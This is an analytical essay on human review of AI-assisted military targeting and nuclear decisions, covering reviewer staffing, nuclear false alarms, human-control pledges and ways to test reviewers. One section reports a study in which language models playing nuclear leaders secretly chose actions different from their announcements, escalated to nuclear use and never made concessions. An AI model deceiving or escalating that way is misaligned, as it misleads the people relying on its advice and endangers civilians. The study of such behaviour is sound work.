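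More experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. Rosbach and colleagues also note that some earlier studies found more reliance under time pressure and others found less. In pilot work for *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), many people said they either ignored the AI or relied on it heavily, so average reliance can hide two groups with opposite problems.

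*Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* found that screeners worked faster but detected less under high time pressure, and that a moderately reliable aid didn't help. These experiments involved decisions made in seconds, so they can't show how long a target review should take. They do suggest that staff shouldn't expect software to make up for all the checking time they cut.

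### 800 hours for 1,000 targets

Suppose a headquarters has 1,000 targets and a full review of each takes four reviewer-hours, or 4,000 hours in total. Forty reviewers working ten hours a day for two days supply 800 hours, or 48 minutes per target. Fully reviewing every target would take 200 reviewers working those two days, or 40 reviewers working ten days.

The headquarters can divide the 800 hours unevenly. If it gives n targets the full four hours, each of the others gets

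(800 − 4n) ÷ (1,000 − n) hours.

| Targets with full review | Hours left for the rest | Time for each other target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 48 minutes |
| 50 | 600 | 38 minutes |
| 100 | 400 | 27 minutes |
| 150 | 200 | 14 minutes |
| 200 | 0 | none |

Dividing review time equally gives the gravest strikes only a fifth of the time they need. In 14 minutes, a reviewer could look at the latest image and search for the address online, but could hardly trace every report to its origin. Giving 150 of these strikes a full review is probably better, provided the criteria for choosing them are sound.

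That division also leaves no hours in reserve. If the short check raises a serious doubt about 5 percent of the other 850 targets, about 43 more will need full review. That would take 170 hours, nearly all the time set aside for the short checks. Unless the headquarters keeps some hours free, those strikes will have to wait or go ahead with the doubts unresolved.

### Letting reviewers' time limit the list

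A headquarters could instead decide how much checking each target needs and work out how many strikes that allows. If 15 percent of targets need four hours and the rest need 30 minutes, the average is

0.15 × 4 + 0.85 × 0.5 = 1.025 hours.

The 800 hours then cover about 780 targets. The remaining 220 need another 225 hours, which the same 40 people can supply in a little over half a day. In this example, checking every target properly briefly delays about a fifth of the list. Afterwards the team could handle about 390 new targets a day, which is within the range the Iran campaign settled into. The opening assault would therefore strain the team most.

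The limit should apply to hours of review, since counting strikes gives a remote radar the same weight as a city power station. Commanders would be tempted to stay within the limit by shortening the checks, so somebody outside the operations staff should set a minimum time for each check. The headquarters should also keep a few reviewers free for targets that appear unexpectedly.

AI could ease the shortage if headquarters used the labour AI saves for review. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, claims in a clip broadcast by Democracy Now! that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 Iraq war took 50 to 100 people six months. In the Iran war, he says, one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. At ten hours a day for 14 days, that person would have had about four minutes for each target.

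Sankar's company sells the software, and he doesn't say whether "planning" included verifying the targets. But even the lower figure for 2003 is 50 people × 26 weeks × 40 hours, or 52,000 hours. A tenth of that would be enough for four-hour reviews of 1,300 targets. Planners would need training to do these reviews, and some of the saving comes from needing fewer planners.

Commanders may prefer to use the time saved for more strikes. Marijan warns in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* that deliberation shrinks when militaries measure success by the speed and scale of targeting. She wants commanders and operators to have the training, time and authority to question recommendations. The staffing plan has to include that time, because an officer who has authority to object but only four minutes per target will seldom find grounds for an objection.

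### Reviewing early and rechecking before launch

For fixed targets, the best way to gain time is to begin the review before the campaign. Staff can establish in peacetime what a building is, who uses it, what stands next to it and which weapon would do the least harm. A recheck shortly before launch can then focus on new images, additions to the no-strike list, civilians who have moved in, and objections raised since the approval.

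Suppose one site in 1,000 changes its use each week. If a staff reviews 1,000 targets ten weeks before a war, about ten will have changed by the first day. Rechecking every target for ten minutes would take 167 hours, so a team with 800 hours would have time to do it.

A recheck that looks only for changes since the last approval would probably have missed the Minab school, because the building's use had changed about a decade earlier. The person doing the recheck should ask what the building is now, without assuming that the old file was right. It also helps if that person didn't approve the target originally, and so has no decision to defend.

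The approval can specify in advance what would cancel it. For a night attack on an arms depot near a block of flats, the approval might lapse if:

- the newest image is more than seven days old
- the launch slips past dawn
- the crew changes the weapon or the aim point
- the no-strike list gains a site inside the hazard area
- anyone reports families sheltering in the depot.

Software could monitor the first four conditions and take the target off the strike list automatically, but only a person could put it back. This lets people make the hard judgement before the rush begins. A junior analyst would only have to report that families had arrived, without having to persuade a general that it matters. In Kabul, a rule suspending the attack if a child was at the site might have helped, though someone would still have had to notice the child and reach the crew within about two minutes.

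Too many conditions would cancel sound strikes for trivial reasons, and an enemy who learned the conditions could imitate them. A few that staff can observe are enough. The order should also specify who tells the crew that a strike is cancelled, and whether the crew can still divert or disarm the weapon after launch.

### When time runs out

If a strike needs full review and the review is unfinished at the deadline, the headquarters should hold the strike. If silence counted as consent, the most overloaded staff would approve the most targets without examining them. Holding a strike on a building usually means moving it to the next day's list with a note of the unanswered question.

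Automatically holding a strike on a fleeting target can lead to deaths. The approval authority could go ahead without the full review if someone is currently watching the target, waiting would probably lead to deaths, and the expected civilian harm stays below the cutoff. The ordinary checks for a dynamic strike would still apply. The officer would record which parts of the full review were missing, and reviewers would complete them afterwards so that they could at least flag any error in the other files that share it.

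If one of those conditions fails, the crew should keep following the target and wait for a better chance. This would let some real launchers escape, including some that later fire. A commander who can't accept that outcome for a particular kind of target needs to prepare more of the review in advance.

Both commanders and reviewers could abuse the rule. A commander may call an ordinary building a fleeting target, so a claim of urgency should come with evidence about the target, not the campaign's timetable. Reviewers who dislike a strike could delay until the time for review runs out, so they should have to name the fact they still need and say how long it will take to find.

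### Self-defence and missile defence

Soldiers under fire can't wait for a four-hour review, so the exemption for self-defence should cover what they need to do to stop the attack, such as hitting the mortar that is shelling them. It shouldn't cover a strike on the city headquarters that ordered the shelling, because destroying the headquarters an hour later would seldom affect whether the soldiers survive. The law of war still applies to anything soldiers do under the exemption.

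Missile defence leaves even less time. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that since the 1980s the US air-defence systems Patriot and Aegis have been able to engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once an operator activates that mode. If the object really is a missile heading for a town, shooting it down threatens far fewer civilians than letting it through, although debris can still kill people.

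Commanders have to deliberate before anyone switches on an air-defense system's automatic mode. They can decide which airspace it covers, what speed and course mark an object as a missile, and who may turn it off, and they can check where airliners fly. The 1988 shootdown of an Iranian airliner shows why these details matter. In that case, though, the crew overrode a correct identification, so more human involvement at the last moment might not have saved the passengers.

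Treating this exception as a precedent for attacks on the ground would be a mistake. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, accepts that military autonomy has real uses but raises concerns about extending it from tightly limited air defence to ground operations and cities. Newer AI systems learn from examples, and their behaviour in unfamiliar conditions is hard to predict. Cities also contain many more things that could be mistaken for targets. A warning of nuclear attack may also leave only minutes to respond, but it raises separate problems.

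### The advantage of moving first

Military officers have long argued that the faster side wins. The US Air Force colonel John Boyd described combat as a loop in which each side observes, orients, decides and acts. A force that completes the loop sooner can act before its enemy has understood the last move. Cory Simpson, a former legal adviser to US Special Operations Command, told Lyngaas that AI is "exponentially increasing" the speed at which commanders have to complete this loop.

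The war in Ukraine gives the argument some support. The Cairo Review's *Governing AI Under Fire in Ukraine* reports that Delta, Ukraine's battlefield mapping system, has helped cut decision cycles from hours to under 30 minutes. According to The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine*, an attack drone can cost as little as $400, and Ukraine set aside $2.8 billion for such drones in 2025. That would buy seven million drones at $400 each. No staff could spend four hours reviewing each drone strike, but a typical attack on a vehicle or a trench wouldn't meet the criteria for full review.

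Speed brings no advantage if the force has misunderstood what it sees. If it mistakes a school for a launch site and destroys it, the enemy's launchers remain intact. A fast force will usually beat a slow, accurate one, provided it stays accurate itself.

If 220 of 1,000 targets were held back for half a day, the fixed sites among them could still lose much of their value within a few hours, because an enemy can move weapons out of depots and send commanders into hiding once the bombing starts. Planners can limit this loss by reviewing air defences, launchers and full depots first and postponing sites that the enemy can't easily empty. If surprise is essential, they can also delay the whole opening attack until the reviews are finished, unless the enemy is about to strike or their force is already under attack.

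### The September 2026 hearing

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI on 16 September 2026. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told members that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions.

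The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's notice for its hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, lists five witnesses: Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA, Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch, Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment and Joe Chapa of the University of Massachusetts Boston. None of them represented the Pentagon or Palantir, so the commission couldn't use the hearing to put the critics' claim directly to the people who run or supply the targeting system.

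Hegseth made the Pentagon's case to the Senate Armed Services Committee in the spring, saying "We absolutely have to stay ahead" and naming targeting cycles among the activities in which AI gives an advantage. In *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI*, Lee (2026) reports that some Democratic lawmakers feared the military was ignoring critical guardrails to advance more quickly.

Hegseth may be right about the advantage, and the witnesses may also be right about the checking. The staffing calculation supports the witnesses when the opening target list is large, because 40 reviewers can't properly examine 1,000 targets in two days, however good the software is. It doesn't show that this is true of every operation, since a force that reviewed its fixed targets months earlier could strike quickly with fewer unchecked files. The Pentagon could answer much of the criticism by publishing how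 many hours people spent verifying the first day's targets in Iran and how many of those targets they removed.

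## Nuclear use, where review may have only minutes

A commander who runs short of time to review a conventional strike can often hold it until the next day. A US president who learns that nuclear missiles are on their way can also wait, but may lose some of the weapons and people needed to respond. Most of the review therefore has to happen years earlier, when officials design the warning system and write the response options. A president deciding whether to use nuclear weapons first, however, may have days to consider it.

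### From warning to order

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the network that carries warnings to the president and orders to the forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on NC3 cites an estimate that the network has 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space.

When satellites or radars detect something, officers assess the signal. If it looks like an attack or an anomaly, the president joins an emergency conference with the Secretary of Defense and other advisers, according to an older Congressional Research Service report, *Defense Primer* (2021). The advisers describe the threat and the possible responses, and the president chooses one or none. Any order goes out with codes that confirm who gave it but do not verify the warning.

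The president can order a nuclear launch without the agreement of advisers or Congress, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *CRS Defense Primers*. General John Hyten, a former head of the command that runs US nuclear forces, said his job was to advise the president, who had the authority to order a launch. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War* says service members must carry out any legal launch order. By design, the system therefore lacks a reviewer with the authority to stop the strike, one element of a full deliberative review.

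An intercontinental missile takes less than 30 minutes from launch to impact. Detection, assessment, the conference, the decision and the launch must all fit into that time. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on command of nuclear forces, analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide. A missile fired from a submarine near the coast would leave less time. Nathan Orlando, a political scientist at Benedictine College, thinks advanced hypersonic weapons could cut the window to three minutes, according to RTVI's *Американский Think Tank*, a Russian-language report on his article in the journal *Survival*.

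### When the president is considering first use

The same legal authority covers a first use, for example against an army that is winning a conventional war, but in that case no incoming missile limits the time for review. The Congressional Research Service raises the possibility of involving Congress in circumstances less extreme than an incoming attack, and the Council on Foreign Relations writes that reformers now focus on preventing an unwise first strike.

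A first use of nuclear weapons could get the same full review as a grave conventional strike, though lawyers would have more to examine. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that using nuclear weapons would generally violate the law of armed conflict, but it left open the extreme case in which a state's survival is at stake. The objection that review takes too long is weak for a first use. A president could still invoke urgency, so the advisers should ask what would be lost by waiting a day, as they would for a strike on a building.

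### Four false alarms

On 5 October 1960, a new radar in Greenland reported a Soviet missile attack with 99.9 percent certainty. Orlando recounts that, before anyone informed the president, the station found that the radar's signals had bounced off the moon rising over Norway. The percentage measured how well the echoes matched the computer's criteria for missiles, and the designers had not allowed for the moon.

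On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a large Soviet strike. Data from a simulated attack had entered the live system. Officers contacted the sites that ran the satellites and radars, and none had detected a launch. Fighter aircraft took off before staff were sure the warning was false.

A failed computer chip caused the alarm of 3 June 1980. Displays at American command posts showed incoming missiles, in numbers that kept changing and differed between posts. Bomber crews started their engines. The warning sensors had again detected nothing, and the inconsistent numbers were a further sign that the alarm was false.

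In both years the fault lay between the sensors and the screens, so the original sensor data was independent evidence. The officers could quickly check what the screens showed against that data, much as the West Point cadets could compare the advice with the picture of the aircraft.

Stanislav Petrov had much less evidence. On 26 September 1983 the Soviet satellite warning system showed five American Minuteman missiles in flight, about 20 minutes away. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and did not report an attack. The alarm was false. The system had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as launches. Ground radars showed nothing, but they could not have detected missiles until later. Petrov was relying on an assumption about how an enemy would behave, and he would have been wrong if the United States had begun with a small salvo aimed at the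 Soviet leadership.

Orlando thinks Petrov's superiors would almost certainly have ordered a launch if he had passed on the warning. That is hard to know, since they could have waited for radar confirmation. These cases also can't show how well people would recognise a real attack, because an officer who dismissed every alarm would have been right all four times.

### What governments have promised

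All five nuclear powers recognised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty have affirmed human control over nuclear weapons, and India and Pakistan have made similar statements. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, collects these statements, which differ in what they cover.

| Text | What people must control |
|---|---|
| US, UK and France, 2022 | All actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
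| US–China statement, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| US law, December 2024 | The execution of the president's decisions |
| US report to treaty members, May 2026 | Informing and executing decisions to start or end nuclear use |

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed the 2024 statement in Lima. The US law is section 1638 of that year's defence authorisation act. It declares a policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the validation of orders and "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying them out. The House had passed a stronger provision that banned spending federal money to launch nuclear weapons with autonomous systems that lack meaningful human control, according to *Why Humans Not AI Should Control Nuclear Weapons* (2024) by FCNL, a Quaker lobbying group. The final text does not include that ban.

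These commitments still stood in late 2026, and Donald Trump had added looser ones with Xi. The Chinese summary of their September summit said that AI "must be kept under human control". The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that these arrangements include no means of enforcement or verification.

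The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI "makes", and that no major military operation should begin without a human. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that the White House had not answered a request for more detail. China's news agency Xinhua gave only a general line about keeping AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Bessent's version is broader than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it is vaguer, because even an official who merely passes on a machine's decision is "involved" in it.

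Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a joint declaration that day. It repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks. The summary in *APEC Summit* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, does not mention AI. Russia has told treaty members that human judgement plays a decisive role in its nuclear forces. It has also opposed putting the phrase "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law doesn't define it.

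### AI that shapes the warning or the options

Suppose a program combines satellite and radar data and reports a 97 percent chance of attack. Another program drafts three responses, all of them nuclear. The president reads both and picks the smallest strike. This satisfies the US–China promise that a human will make the decision, even though software supplied the reason to act and left out the option of waiting.

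The American wording on "informing" decisions goes further than that, but a person can be in the loop for informing the president just by reading the program's output aloud. Encode, an advocacy group that helped draft section 1638, says the policy permits AI in early warning and strategic communications (Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*). The Arms Control Association found no agreed definitions or limits for AI tools in nuclear operations, and no active talks among the major nuclear powers on applying the principle.

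AI could influence decisions well before any warning of an attack. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* describes "left of launch" operations, which aim to predict an enemy's missile launch and prevent it. A mistaken prediction could lead to a strike on another country's nuclear forces, and that country might launch its missiles in response. The preemptive strike could use conventional weapons, so a promise that covers only nuclear use wouldn't apply to it.

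AI's role in nuclear operations still seems limited. Existing US warning systems are semi-automated (Agahi, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, 2026), but that does not mean they rely on modern machine learning. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, interviewed for War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), say the Pentagon is giving nuclear operations lower priority than its other uses of AI, though work continues in areas such as the cybersecurity of NC3. That makes this a good time to set limits, before staff come to depend on the tools.

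### Extending meaningful human control

*Meaningful human control* comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where it means that a person must be able to understand and stop what the weapon does. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, want to apply it to decision-support systems as well. Under their extended version, decision-makers must be able to:

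- assess whether what the system claims to perceive is true
- form a considered judgement of its recommendations
- evaluate the likely effects of acting on them
- filter out information and advice.

Their argument starts from the hope that AI will give leaders more time by detecting a launch sooner. They reply that someone must then check the AI:

extra time for the decision = time the AI saves − extra time spent checking it

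If the software saves three minutes but checking its output takes five, the president has two fewer minutes to decide. Amoroso and colleagues give three reasons to expect slow checks. High average accuracy can't establish whether a particular alarm is one of the rare mistakes, machine-learning systems make errors that a person looking at the same data would avoid, and their reasoning is often opaque.

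The argument is sound but doesn't apply equally to every tool. Officers also had to check the computers of 1979, and did so by going back to the data from each sensor. If an AI system flags a faint signal and leaves the satellite and radar data available side by side, checking need not take longer than it did then. The risk is greatest when the software merges the data into one score and officers can no longer see what came from each sensor.

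Amoroso and colleagues propose interfaces that suit human limits and slow down the gravest decisions, clearly assigned responsibilities, and training in scepticism. They would like a treaty or, failing that, rules in national military manuals. These measures suit a first use well, but a ten-minute decision leaves little room to slow anything down, and training can't make an opaque model quick to verify. If no one can meet the standard in the time available, the standard implies either not using such a model for warning or removing the need to decide in ten minutes.

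### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models act as leaders of rival nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. They had 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to represent an accident.

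Payne reports percentages. Since each model took a side 14 times, they convert to these counts:

| Highest level reached was at least | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling, such as alerts | 14 | 14 | 13 |
| Use of tactical nuclear weapons | 12 | 11 | 9 |
| Threat of strategic nuclear attack | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| All-out strategic nuclear war | 0 | 1 | 2 |

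The accident rule caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars, although the model had already chosen extreme actions. Gemini chose its only all-out war deliberately. Both sides made nuclear signals in 95 percent of games, a figure that some news reports have misreported. Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* describes it as the share of scenarios in which models "resorted to nuclear blackmail or escalation", but an alert alone counts as a nuclear signal.

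The deadline result matters most for review. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons on one of six occasions in games without a deadline and on all eight in games with one. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed.

No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession, however badly it was losing. The mildest action any model took was returning to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9 percent of choices. If an adviser built on such a model drafted the president's options, it might leave out a concession that could end the crisis, and the president wouldn't know to ask for it.

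According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), an earlier study also found that all five models it tested were prone to sudden escalation in a simulated 14-day crisis with 27 possible actions. Another earlier study compared models with national security experts in a US–China crisis. Payne says the models were significantly more aggressive, but *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) quotes the study as saying that they "can be more aggressive" and that changes in the scenario affected them strongly.

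Payne's study has considerable limits. Its models played leaders competing to win a game, whereas a real system would presumably advise a person. No humans played the same scenarios for comparison, all the games were in English, and each model appeared only 14 times. Later models may behave differently. The results can't predict what a president with an AI adviser would do, but they are a good reason to test any such adviser under deadlines and check which options it omits. A more useful experiment would give officials a model's list of options and test whether they notice what is missing.

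### Dropping launch under attack

*Launch under attack* means firing in response to an incoming strike before it lands. Without that option, the president could wait to see whether anything exploded, and a false alarm would become apparent within half an hour. If the attack was real, staff could then examine who was responsible and what response was justified.

The deterrence objection is that an enemy might hope to destroy land-based missiles, or kill the president, before any order went out. During the Cold War, US doctrine held that deterring a Soviet attack required the ability to retaliate after a Soviet first strike. Supporters of the current posture add that the United States already has forces that would survive an attack, and that the president does not have to launch on warning.

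That last reply also supports the critics. If enough weapons would survive on submarines, the country gives up fairly little by waiting. A president who keeps the option will face pressure to use it within ten minutes, on evidence that may be wrong. For the United States, dropping the option looks like the strongest remedy, as long as submarines stay hidden and surviving leaders can reach them. Future AI might weaken the case for dropping it by making the oceans easier to search, a possibility that former US officials Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire discuss in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. The case is also weaker for a country with few weapons that could survive a first strike.

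### Waiting for a second kind of sensor

Satellites detect the heat of a launch, and radars track the missile in flight. Requiring both to detect an attack before treating it as real protects against a fault in either one. American specialists call this *dual phenomenology*.

Some invented numbers show how much it can help. Suppose the chance of a real attack on a given day is one in a million, and the satellites raise a false alarm once every ten years, or on one day in 3,650. If they always detect a real attack, the chance that an alarm is real is

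0.000001 ÷ (0.000001 + 1/3,650) = 0.0036, or about 0.4 percent.

Suppose the radar also detects every real attack and confirms one false alarm in 1,000. An alarm from both sensors then has a 78 percent chance of being real. But if the same software processes both signals, and its faults make the radar confirm one false alarm in 10, the chance falls to 3.5 percent.

In a severe crisis, when the daily chance of attack might be one in 1,000, an alarm from the satellites alone would have a 78 percent chance of being real. Officers will find a false alarm most convincing in such a crisis. Launching in response would still carry a 22 percent chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake, which is an enormous risk.

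The objection is that waiting for radar confirmation leaves the president fewer minutes to decide. An enemy could also destroy or jam the radars to prevent confirmation. A rule could allow for this by treating the loss of a radar as a reason to raise the alert and protect the leadership, but not as proof of a missile attack. The rule has little downside if the country can ride out an attack, but if it can't, losing those minutes is a serious drawback.

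### Keeping AI out of some functions

A government could allow AI to defend NC3 against hackers and schedule maintenance but bar it from declaring that an attack is under way, ranking the president's options or sending a launch order. Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would prohibit using AI in decisions to launch nuclear weapons, according to Newsmax's *Sen. Slotkin Introduces Bill Limiting Pentagon AI Use* (2026). A bill in the Office of Senator Gillibrand's *SAM AI Bill* (2026) is wider and would class any use of AI in NC3 as "high-consequence". In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* called on every nuclear-armed state to examine its systems for risks from AI.

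Some strategists want more automation to strengthen deterrence. A "dead hand" system would retaliate even if an attack killed the leaders or cut their communications, so an enemy could gain nothing by striking them first. Orlando, who opposes the idea, says its main attraction is the certainty of retaliation. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because they reduce human control.

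But a dead hand that mistook an earthquake or a communications failure for an attack would carry out the threat in error, with no officer like Petrov to doubt the warning. A country can get much of the same assurance from submarines and from officials with authority to act if the president dies, though delegating that authority means more people could start a nuclear war.

Banning AI that assesses warnings has a different drawback, because officers might miss a real attack that the software would have detected, or take longer to recognise a false alarm. One compromise would be to use the software only to present evidence that an alarm is false. Even that could be dangerous if an enemy learned to make a real attack look like a malfunction, so officers would still need to see what each sensor had detected.

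## Testing whether the review works

To test the review, an inspector needs to know what share of wrong targets reviewers stop and what share of sound ones they stop by mistake. The targeting headquarters' files contain neither figure, because nobody knew at the time which targets were wrong. The files do contain signed approval forms, but these don't show whether the people who signed them would have noticed a school on the list. Inspectors can instead measure how long reviews took and count refusals, written reasons and changes, but a review that catches almost nothing can do well on all four measures.

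### Time and refusals

Time per decision is better evidence of a bad review than of a good one. A reviewer who approved a 40-page package in 20 seconds didn't read it, but one who took an hour may have left the file open unread or spent the hour on the wrong question, as happened with the eight hours of watching in Kabul. Averages also hide the worst cases. A staff that spends four hours on each of ten packages and two minutes on each of 90 others averages 26 minutes per package, even though 90 of them got only two. The shortest times are more informative, especially alongside a log of the documents each reviewer opened.

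The refusal rate reveals even less on its own. Suppose software recommends 1,000 targets, of which 20 are wrong. A reviewer who refuses 20 at random will catch, on average,

20 × 20 ÷ 1,000 = 0.4 wrong targets.

A skilled reviewer might also refuse 20 and catch 16.

| | Refuses at random | Skilled reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong targets refused | 0.4 | 16 |
| Sound targets refused | 19.6 | 4 |
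| Wrong targets approved | 19.6 | 4 |

Refusing more targets doesn't help much if the reviewer can't tell wrong targets from sound ones. If 20 of 1,000 targets are wrong, a reviewer who refuses 200 at random will, on average, catch four of the wrong ones and reject 196 sound ones. The right refusal rate also depends on the quality of the list. If analysts clean up the database and only five of the next 1,000 targets are wrong, a good reviewer should refuse fewer, and a commander who demands a steady 2 percent will get refusals of sound targets. A sudden change in the refusal rate is still worth investigating, for instance if refusals stop in the week a campaign speeds up.

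### Written reasons and changes to a strike

A reason written by a person can show that somebody thought about the target. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Military Times, 2026) reports that the Claude model inside Maven drafted legal justifications for strikes as it ranked the targets. An inspector who reads many of these justifications can judge how well the model writes, but not whether a person thought about the target.

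A better check is whether the stated reason cites something that would be absent if the target were civilian. "Confirmed military facility" fails this check, while "Armed guards changed shifts at the gate on Tuesday" passes. A reason that passes can still be wrong about the target, since the guards may have been at a neighboring base. Inspectors should ignore writing style, because a careful analyst may write clumsily.

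Changes to a strike, such as a smaller bomb or a different hour, suggest that reviewers considered the people nearby. But planners who expect reviewers to choose a smaller bomb can propose one that is larger than needed, and good planners may leave nothing to change. A change can also increase the harm if a building has been misidentified. For example, moving an attack to night to protect a school would endanger workers if the building is actually a factory with a night shift. Inspectors should therefore count only changes that reduce the expected harm, and check the estimate of that harm against separate evidence.

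### Planted test packages

The direct way to find out what reviewers miss is to give them packages with planted errors. Airports test baggage screeners this way by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. A targeting inspector could take the file on a real clinic, attach an old record that calls it a barracks, and add it to the day's packages. The reviewers shouldn't know which package is the test. The firing system must be unable to act on the test package, and an officer outside the review should withdraw it as soon as the reviewers decide.

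A perfect score proves less than it seems to. If reviewers miss a share m of wrong targets, and the tests are independent and equally hard, the chance that they get through n tests without a miss is

(1 − m)ⁿ.

A review with a miss rate of 9.5 percent has about a 5 percent chance (0.905³⁰) of getting through 30 tests without a miss. Thirty tests without a miss therefore rule out only miss rates above roughly 10 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence.

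| Tests | Misses | True miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 26% |
| 30 | 0 | about 10% |
| 30 | 1 | 15% |
| 100 | 0 | 3% |
| 300 | 0 | 1% |

Showing that the miss rate is below 1 percent takes about 300 tests with no misses, or about 470 with one. At four reviewer-hours each, 300 tests would occupy the 40 reviewers in the earlier staffing example for three full days. Most of this testing has to happen before a war. Several headquarters could pool their results, but a good average might then hide one staff that reviews poorly.

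It takes far fewer tests to expose a poor review than to confirm an excellent one. Reviewers who miss 40 percent of wrong targets have only a 0.6 percent chance of getting through ten tests without a miss. A small programme is therefore worth running even if it can never certify that a staff is excellent.

The result also depends on which errors the inspectors plant. Beck and colleagues found that typing errors are easier to catch than errors of understanding, so a test full of wrong digits would overstate how well a targeting staff catches errors. The planted errors should resemble past failures, such as a building that has changed its use, coordinates derived by an unsuitable method, or an innocent driver whose behaviour looks suspicious. Each kind needs its own run of tests, because 30 tests spread over three kinds give only ten of each.

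If one package in ten contains a planted error, reviewers will probably be more alert than they would be when one in 50 is wrong, and the test will overstate how well they normally do. A headquarters might still plant errors that often, since the extra alertness would also help with real targets.

Some test packages should describe valid targets that look odd, because otherwise reviewers could pass by refusing everything. Others should include a correct warning from the software, to test whether anyone heeds it. The test should run until someone cancels or approves the strike, because noticing a problem is not enough, as the Belgrade and Minab cases showed. If an analyst recognises that the target is a clinic and the commander approves the attack anyway, inspectors should record a miss.

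### Records of what reviewers saw

During the US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria in 2019, Maven's image-recognition software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander then called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they had been on their way home from work at an olive press. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Shabibi reports that the public learned of Maven's role only in 2026, from the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*.

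To reconstruct a decision like that, an investigator needs a copy of what was on the screen when the officer decided. The current database won't do, because someone may have corrected it since. For each strike that gets full review, the headquarters should save:

- the evidence, with its dates and sources
- the software version, its recommendation, rank and confidence score
- each warning, who saw it and who dismissed it
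- the candidate targets the software filtered out
- the reviewers' first judgements, objections and final decisions, with times.

Such a record could settle the main dispute about Minab, which is whether the officers who used Maven ever saw the warnings in the other program. Staff have to save a language model's answer itself, because asking the same question later may produce a different one.

Human Rights Watch lists missing documentation among the reasons users and investigators can't question an AI system's output, alongside military secrecy and suppliers' trade secrets. Militaries can protect secrets by restricting who reads these records, so secrecy is a poor reason for not keeping them. A more practical worry is that officers will write down fewer doubts if they expect an investigator to read them all. Protecting people who object, and using the records mainly to fix faults, would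 reduce that risk.

Investigators can also show the saved screen to fresh reviewers. They should mix it in with ordinary cases, because reviewers who know that the target was a school will find the clues obvious. If most of the fresh reviewers also approve the strike, replacing the original officer won't solve the problem.

### Auditing approved strikes

Auditors can look for errors that nobody planted by drawing a random sample of approved strikes and checking each one again with evidence the first reviewers didn't use. Waiting for complaints isn't enough, because people in remote or enemy-held areas may have no way to complain.

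Small audits have the same weakness as small tests. In the example with 1,000 recommendations, each reviewer approves 980. If auditors recheck 100 of each reviewer's approvals and recognise every error, they have a 65 percent chance of finding no errors in the skilled reviewer's sample and a 12 percent chance of finding none in the sample from the reviewer who refused at random.

Auditors must also decide whose account of the damage to believe. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, has collected reports on US operations in Somalia since 2007. Its *US Forces in Somalia* gives 91 to 167 civilian deaths, counting local reports that Airwars graded as fair and cases that US forces confirmed. US forces had confirmed five deaths. Auditors who relied on the military's figure would conclude that review in Somalia hardly ever failed.

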